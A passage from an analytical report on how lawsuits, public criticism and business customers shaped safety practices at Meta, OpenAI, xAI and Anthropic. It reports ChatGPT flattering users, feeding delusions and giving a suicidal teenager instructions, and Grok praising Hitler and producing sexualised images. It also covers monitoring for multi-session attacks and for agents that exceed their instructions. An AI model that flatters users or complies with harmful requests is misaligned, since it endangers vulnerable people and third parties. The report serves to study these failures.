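An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. But Bansal and Hendrix quote an expert who believes the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so regulators may learn much more about Instagram without parents hearing much of it.

### Rules for chatbots

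Meta's internal rules also allowed its AI chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes the rules, which were in a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked. It did not release the revised version.

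A senator announced an investigation the next day. By the end of August 2025, Meta had said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

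Public exposure made Meta more careful here much faster than it had with Instagram. A chatbot rule is easy to change, and hardly anyone would defend this one in public. But earlier warnings had not been enough. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that Meta loosened its limits on explicit role-play after families had sued another company, Character.AI, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

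### The legal cost of knowing

If a company calls its app safe while its own studies find otherwise, those studies can help prove in court that it misled people. Stanford Law School's *What's at Stake in the Meta Trial* says that the more "daylight" there is between what employees said internally and what the company told the public, the worse for Meta. Before the Oakland trial, the judge indicated that the states could use internal documents to show what Meta knew, according to Daily Journal's *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial* (2026).

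Suppose a company suspects that a feature harms teenagers, and that a study would almost certainly confirm the harm. If the company keeps the feature, it has an even chance of losing a lawsuit. Damages would be $200 million, or $600 million if its files prove that managers knew about the harm. Removing the feature would cost the company $250 million in advertising revenue and, for simplicity, would end the legal risk.

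| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do no study, keep the feature | $100 million |
| Study it, keep the feature | $300 million |
| Study it, remove the feature | $250 million |

The cheapest choice is not to study the feature. The manager in Lyon and Maxwell's model similarly avoids installing a monitoring system, except that here the penalty comes from a court. The law can reverse this incentive by punishing companies for ignorance they could have avoided. If a company that should have studied the feature also had to pay $600 million, skipping the study would cost $300 million on average, and the cheapest choice would be to study the feature and remove it. California's law on failure to warn already covers dangers that a manufacturer should reasonably have known about.

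Companies can also reduce the risk by having lawyers supervise the research, because the lawyers' advice may be privileged. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Oakland judge said a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and not protected. She later ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. If judges keep narrowing the privilege, companies will find it harder to hide studies but will also have more reason not to begin them.

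### Firms that sell to businesses

The same law applies to enterprise firms. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an asbestos manufacturer, wrote to a lawyer at a competitor, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Both companies sold much of their asbestos to other businesses. Decades later, workers who had never bought anything from them used such letters in court, and Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982.

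Other companies seem worried about the recent rulings on privilege. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, led a coalition that asked an appeals court to reverse Judge Williams's decision. The court declined in July, finding no clear and indisputable error.

The evidence on AI developers is thinner. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that only 4% of those from five large developers dealt with high-stakes matters in real use, such as medical advice, persuasion and invented facts. They argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to avoid such research. But the share among university papers was only 6%, and universities do not face the same lawsuits, so lack of data or interest may explain much of the shortage of such research.

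Selling to businesses can increase or reduce what a developer records about its models. A hospital that wants to see test results before it buys gives the developer a reason to write them down. But a developer often sees less of what happens once another company has built a product on its model. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying how people use Claude, covered users of Anthropic's own app but not business customers who connected to the model directly. Lawsuits are also less likely to reveal an enterprise firm's research. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment may never learn that a model was involved, or which developer had studied the fault.

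## ChatGPT and Grok under public criticism

Much of Meta's research on teenagers became public through leaks and lawsuits. OpenAI itself published some of the most damaging facts about ChatGPT, often soon after users or journalists complained. It also made the chatbot safer in ways outsiders could measure. But many users liked being flattered by ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave in to them more than once.

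### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised everything they wrote, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Sycophancy can be harmful, because the updated model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

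OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as accuracy and safety. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal weakened the main one, which had limited flattery.

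Suppose a user submits a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 10%, the frank answer wins 7.6 to 6.3. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6. The flattering answer wins whenever user ratings count for more than about 29%. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it suspected that changes to the model's memory and training data also played a part.

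Some employees had noticed the problem before the release. OpenAI had tested several versions on small groups of users, and one that staff called HH did best because people preferred its answers and came back more often. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had tried it after these tests and said it felt off. According to three employees, that team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

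OpenAI admitted that it had given the user tests more weight than its own testers' doubts, and said this was "the wrong call". But it also wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, which makes the warning sound vaguer than it does in the employees' account. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague, while some of the employees spoke anonymously and may have wanted to defend their team.

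OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022, before it sold a chatbot to anyone, so having business customers cannot explain the difference. The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with malicious users. Strauss and colleagues found a similar focus across AI companies, whose disclosures about risk centred on malicious use and ignored profit-driven uses that might do as much harm.

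### A partial withdrawal

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after releasing the update and began withdrawing it the next day. By then, users had mocked the chatbot in public and journalists were preparing stories, but no regulator had intervened and nobody had sued over the update.

In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, called this explanation "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published the much fuller account of its training and testing, which Willison compared to a good engineering report on a system failure. In this case, criticism led OpenAI to disclose more. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a release even when users liked the model, and to publish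 known limitations of smaller updates.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and told the public that its responses were "more balanced". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore kept using a model that OpenAI considered too flattering, and it remained the default until August.

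### Delusion and suicide

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, gave him practical instructions. Other users came to believe that they lived in a simulation or could speak to spirits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases that journalists find cannot show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

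OpenAI also knew little about the delusions. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign propaganda and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Altman learned of the delusions partly from puzzling emails from users in March.

People at OpenAI already knew about the general danger. In 2020 the company sold access to its models to Replika, an app whose users created chatbot companions and often fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model behind the app and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicide. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI was stricter with a business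 customer in 2021 than it later planned to be with its own users, which fits Amodei's view of consumer firms. But it also had much less revenue to protect in 2021.

In late 2024 OpenAI and researchers at MIT studied ChatGPT users' emotional attachment, the company's first study of the subject. They surveyed more than 4,000 people and followed 981 others recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use the chatbot more. The finding was still awkward for OpenAI, which measured success partly by how often people returned.

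After August 2025, OpenAI used a sample of conversations to estimate what share of users showed signs of crisis in a given week. The table applies the percentages published in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
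| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, and they are based on signs in text rather than diagnoses. Any group of 800 million people also includes many who are ill or suicidal for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. However, mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's users resemble the wider population, a flattering chatbot might affect 40–120 million of them more than others, although most may never come to harm.

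OpenAI published these figures voluntarily, and they led to bad headlines. It announced at the same time that it had improved the model, so it could present the problem together with a remedy.

### What changed in the product

The clearest improvement was to the model itself. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less and challenged delusions more. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and giving specific advice. The MIT researchers also found that it did significantly better in simulated crises, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

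OpenAI updated GPT-5 again in October with help from more than 170 mental health experts. On a set of difficult test conversations, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence, The Decoder reports. The lower figures are for the August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had introduced as safer. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI wrote both the standards and the tests, and real conversations are usually easier, but the independent tests of GPT-5 also show improvement.

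Long conversations remained a weakness. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in them, and the Stanford team found that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that built up over many messages. In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which help the model keep track of signs that a user may harm themselves or others. Users in its internal tests showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so the summaries do not seem to have made ChatGPT much less popular.

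Other changes relied more on parents and on guesses about users' ages. A week after Raine's parents sued, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Parents can now receive an alert if their child seems to be planning self-harm, but only if they have set up the controls. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting users' ages to apply stricter rules to minors. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely*, some adults complained that the system had mistaken them for children, and they could correct the error through an outside identity-checking company.

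A few measures changed little beyond presentation. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions, but users can ignore these suggestions as easily as they ignored Instagram's reminders. The notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not reduce mistakes. New personality settings such as "friendly" and "quirky" did change how the chatbot wrote, but they partly restored the warmth whose loss had made some people feel abandoned.

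The lawsuits cannot have caused all of this. OpenAI's head of safety systems was already presenting plans for vulnerable users in June 2025, and GPT-5 came out almost three weeks before the Raine family sued. Emails from users, press reports and the company's own research are more likely causes of that first improvement. The parental controls followed the lawsuit closely, although OpenAI said the work was already under way.

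### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued on 26 August 2025. They pointed out that OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

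In January 2026 a San Francisco judge combined 13 cases for joint handling, according to *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December. Plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court in July to expect at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, is also a defendant.

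A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful, whereas people who sue over a service generally have to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that features such as emotional intimacy are design choices and that a design can be defective.

One newer case involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that he discussed ancient philosophy with ChatGPT and that his father believes these conversations convinced him a person of his character was bound to suffer. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he mentioned suicide. No court has tested these claims, but if they are accurate,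 serious failures continued after the October update, the parental controls and the start of age prediction.

Some lawsuits against OpenAI concern victims who had not used ChatGPT themselves. A Connecticut man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoia, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over the deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also sued after a school shooting in February. OpenAI had flagged the killer's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026), and the families say it should have told the authorities. OpenAI has said that it banned the account months earlier but did not see the imminent threat that its rules then required for a police report. Unlike the people who lived near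 most polluting factories in the older studies, these third parties may be able to impose a large cost on the company, though they still need to show that ChatGPT contributed to another person's actions.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states used the same outside lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate investigations. The complaints also cite OpenAI's own admissions about AI agents that misbehaved. A company's own records of harm can help its opponents in court, as Meta found with its internal studies, and OpenAI had disclosed some of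 this evidence voluntarily.

There is less evidence that users have punished OpenAI. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 1 billion in August 2026. The best-known boycott of ChatGPT was over a military contract, not mental health.

### Users who wanted the old ChatGPT back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman agreed to restore GPT-4o, the more dangerous model, for paying subscribers.

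In early September OpenAI announced a system that would move sensitive conversations to a model better equipped to handle them. When it began testing the system later that month, switching models message by message, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed and complained. This time OpenAI defended the safeguard. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) and explained that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

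In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI says that it aims for healthy engagement and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. The memo shows that managers thought the safer model was hurting the business soon after they introduced it, but not that anyone decided to make the model less safe to reach the goal.

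OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With 800 million users, that could be as many as 800,000 people. A small, attached group of customers had helped keep a riskier model available for six months.

Altman announced another concession in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would soon allow verified adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The company planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but announced the feature before the council could answer.

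OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. They feared that sexual chats would encourage unhealthy attachment and reach minors, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. TechSpot notes that OpenAI said it was concentrating on other products, the same reason it gave for closing its video app Sora that week. Both explanations may be true. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI by then wanted research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before it made a decision. This reversed the order of its original plan.

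The feature had not caused a scandal, because nobody had used it yet. Its opponents could foresee one, having seen the lawsuits over ChatGPT and the scandal over Grok's sexual images, and they had influence over OpenAI that ordinary subscribers lack.

### Unwelcome economic research

OpenAI's openness about mental health may not extend to jobs. In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

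OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work on how people use AI and where it might cause disruption, and that the company had expanded the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it should also build solutions because it was bringing AI into the world.

This evidence is weaker than the emails from Meta. Most of the sources were anonymous, and no suppressed paper has become public for outsiders to compare with what OpenAI published. Research teams also drop weak papers for ordinary reasons. Still, Cunningham had firsthand knowledge of the work, and Kwon's message would allow OpenAI to hold back a finding until it has a remedy to announce.

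OpenAI published its figures on users in distress even though it had a motive to withhold them. By then the public knew that ChatGPT's conversations could reveal such distress, so silence would have looked suspicious. Outsiders have much less idea what the company knows about jobs. Lyon and Maxwell's model of disclosure predicts that a firm will stay silent when others cannot tell whether it has bad news. This is a plausible explanation of OpenAI's behaviour, but not an established one. Governments and investors also care about forecasts of job losses, so the motive for silence need not come from consumers.

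### Grok

xAI's Grok is even more exposed to the public than ChatGPT, because it answers posts in full view on X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insulted people with Jewish surnames. Days earlier, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them.

xAI deleted that instruction and many of the posts, and apologised on 12 July. It blamed a change that had been active for 16 hours, which told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. Grok had therefore echoed extremists. The cause resembles that of ChatGPT's flattery, since both companies had pushed a chatbot to please the person in front of it. xAI also published the new instructions, so outsiders could check that part of the repair.

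Public embarrassment seems to have been enough to make xAI act within hours. A Turkish court restricted some of Grok's posts the next day, but for insulting the country's president, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. The scandal barely slowed xAI's business. The company released a more powerful model, Grok 4, a day after the posts, and the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI the following week.

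Grok's image tool caused a longer scandal. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did, even when the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of the pictures were publicly visible on X.

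The people in the photographs were third parties, whether or not they had X accounts. The customers were the people requesting the pictures, so xAI could not expect them to demand a stricter tool. On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. This reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but subscribers still could. Grok's separate app remained open to nonpaying users.

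Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Two days later California's attorney general announced an inquiry, and X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. Reuters journalists tested Grok afterwards and could still get sexualised pictures of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent.

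The order of events suggests that governments rather than users forced the stricter rule, since public criticism alone had led only to the restriction to subscribers. Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Neither company did so that month, though either may have pressed xAI in private.

ChatGPT and Grok both depend on a mass audience, yet OpenAI abandoned sexual content before releasing it, while xAI had marketed a "Spicy" mode. The difference probably owes more to who could object inside each company. OpenAI's staff, advisers and investors opposed Sam Altman's plan, and the company shelved it. Elon Musk controlled xAI and had himself promoted looser limits on Grok.

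## Anthropic and its business customers in 2026

When ChatGPT's users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI brought back a riskier model within about a day. In 2026, Anthropic also made a concession to business customers who objected to a safeguard that let the company store what they typed. It worked with them on a replacement.

### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a version of its restricted Mythos model with extra safeguards, on general sale. Many companies had used earlier Claude models under zero data retention, but Anthropic withdrew that option for Fable 5 and other Mythos-class models. It would store every prompt and output for 30 days, even when customers used the model through another company's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety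 Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic could keep content for up to two years if its systems flagged it as breaking Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic's reason was that a filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Suppose a criminal uses a different stolen account on each of three days. On Monday he asks Claude how to tell which version of a program a server runs, on Tuesday how a known flaw in that version works, and on Wednesday for a script that copies files from many computers at once. A security engineer might make any of these requests. To see the pattern, someone must still have Monday's request on Wednesday and connect the three accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen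 credentials from one session to the next.

Before any dispute with customers, Anthropic had studied how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It had finished an internal report on the subject by 2 April, according to the change log for its safety policy. The June rule made no difference to people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations for safety purposes.

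Within a day, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which traces the story to The Verge. The block applied to the model menu in internal versions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, where staff could still use other Claude models, Free Press Journal reports. Microsoft feared that an investigation of flagged content could expose customer data and company secrets to a rival, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Yet Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to its own cloud customers and recommending it for reviewing contracts and weighing credit risk.

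Banks, hospitals and law firms had more specific objections. If Anthropic stored their data, they would have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move a share price, so an Anthropic employee reviewing a flagged conversation might not be allowed to read it.

### What the banks helped to design

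On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were large buyers who chose to take part. Their wishes may therefore differ from those of smaller companies.

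A customer that turns on all of its options gets the following arrangement:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs go into storage in its own cloud account. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who may open the files and keeps a log of who does.
2. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, for stolen passwords, and for AI agents that exceed their instructions.
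3. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security staff look up the conversations and decide what happened. They then report back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay for the storage and have to find people to handle the alerts. Wells Fargo's head of information security said the system "gives us exactly what we asked for".

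OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives much the same reason for the system and criticises unnamed rivals for requiring customers to hand over sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) names Anthropic as the obvious target of that criticism.

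| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What software checks | Patterns across requests | Patterns across requests |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may share content with OpenAI to appeal |
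| What the developer learns | What the customer reports after its review | The type and severity of the alert |

The last row shows the main difference. When its system finds a risk, OpenAI receives a limited signal, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer without waiting for the customer's account of events. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from a customer so that it can investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its software has flagged. Anthropic has kept some power, since its usage policy, filters on individual requests and enforcement systems still apply to everyone.

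OpenAI's announcement came 13 days before Anthropic's and may have hastened it, but Anthropic's work was already under way. Help Net Security reports that security chiefs from eight financial firms had spent months on the design with Anthropic.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic no longer holds the data, and its staff can no longer read a suspicious conversation, as they could under the June rule. How much this matters depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen a bank employee's password, the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does, and the bank's staff may be better placed to do it because they can check whether the employee was on holiday that week.

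The arrangement is weaker when the customer is at fault. A manager at an engineering company might tell staff to use Claude to break into a competitor's network. The alert would go to the engineering company, which has good reason to call it a false alarm. The competitor, which has no say in where the logs are kept, would never hear of it. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, which should keep out some bad actors, but a company can pass a check and still employ such a manager.

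Misuse spread across several companies could also be harder to detect. An attacker might use stolen passwords from a bank, an insurer and a law firm, and each company would store its own part of the evidence. In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts but does not explain whether the software can connect different customers' stores. It also does not give the length of the rolling window. Help Net Security notes that an attacker might outwait the window by spacing requests out.

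The comparison with the period before June is more favorable to Anthropic. Companies with zero data retention then had no monitoring across sessions, so customers who adopt the new system accept more scrutiny than they did in the spring. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes Anthropic as backing away from its rule. That is true of who holds the data, but someone must still store it.

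The transitional arrangement was a bigger concession than the design of the new system. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready, and later extended this to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the exemption as temporary, limits it to customers' internal applications and allows Anthropic to withdraw it. The new system did not enter public beta until 23 November, so for almost 12 weeks some large companies could use these models with only the request-by-request checks that Anthropic had called insufficient in June. Anthropic evidently preferred that risk to making those customers wait.

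The rollout was still incomplete in late November. The beta worked on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, but support for Microsoft's cloud was still planned. Amazon and Google operate the safeguards on the services they manage. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, says it built the system in partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic still stored prompts and outputs for at least 30 days for every business that had neither an exemption nor a place in the beta.

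This is the clearest case so far of the fourth prediction, that large customers win exemptions from safeguards. Consumers have no comparable option. The business buyers objected to who would read the results of Anthropic's checks for misuse. They did not ask Anthropic to stop looking for misuse, and many said they wanted help monitoring AI agents. The effect on disclosure may take longer to appear. Anthropic publishes reports on attacks it has investigated, and these may include less about large companies once its staff can no longer read the conversations.

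### The hidden downgrades

Fable 5 caused a second argument in the same week. Its system card, a 319-page safety document, revealed that the model would quietly pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. A researcher using Fable 5 to build an AI system could therefore receive worse help without knowing it.

AI researchers complained loudly about the restriction. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had it backwards. If the aim was to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, he said, the developer with the best model should stop using it for such work and let everyone else use it.

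The day after the release, Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy. Users would now see when a flagged request fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and programmers who connected to the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. But Anthropic kept the restriction, saying it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in AI, for example by improving the software that runs on their chips. It also noted that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude.

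There is a reasonable argument for hiding a safeguard, because someone who can see each refusal can rephrase the request until it works. But secrecy also harms honest customers, since a scientist who gets a poor answer may blame the experiment. After a public backlash, Anthropic became more open within a day but kept its underlying policy, which is the opposite of the second prediction. However, this change was easy to make, because Anthropic had already disclosed the practice deep in a long document, and telling users about each downgrade cost it little revenue.

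### What business buyers mean by safety

The enterprise firm Cohere designs its safety features around the business that will use them. Its 2025 technical report on Command A, a language model for businesses, describes core rules that always apply, on matters such as self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Business customers can choose how strict the model is beyond those rules. A contextual mode allows fuller discussion of sensitive subjects, and a strict mode avoids them.

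A hospital and a toy shop have good reasons to set up a model differently, because hospital staff need to discuss overdoses and the toy shop would rather its chatbot never mentioned them. Cohere's report names two concerns that matter especially to businesses: the ability to adjust the model in this way, and fairness between groups, for instance when a model summarises job applications. An unfair summary can harm an applicant who has never bought anything from Cohere, so this kind of safety does protect some third parties. The employer also has a reason to want fair summaries, since it could face a discrimination claim.

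The banks' demands to Anthropic were narrower. According to the head of the group that represented them, they wanted to settle who holds the data, who holds the keys, what the automated review can see and when a person may look. These points all protect the banks' own information and don't address how often the monitoring would miss someone preparing a biological weapon.

Even a bank that cared a great deal about such a danger would struggle to tell which model was safer. Suppose one developer's model gives someone decisive help with a catastrophic attack once in 100 million sessions, and a rival's does so once in a billion. If the bank tries each model in 100,000 sessions before buying, it has a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure in the first and a 0.01% chance in the second, so about 99.9% of the time it will see no such failure in either. The rival's model is ten times safer, but the rival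 can't prove this in a trial and will find it hard to charge more.

A bank can easily tell whether a model invents account balances, because that happens often enough to count. To judge the risk of rare disasters, it must rely on outside evaluators or the developer's word. Large buyers could demand independent tests as a condition of sale. Eight financial firms that can negotiate together over encryption keys could presumably do so, but most of the benefit of such tests would go to people outside the banks.

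### Who pays for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models mathematically how much business customers would pay for ordinary safety. The model has one AI provider and several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot cuts their costs but sometimes causes accidents, for instance by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty.

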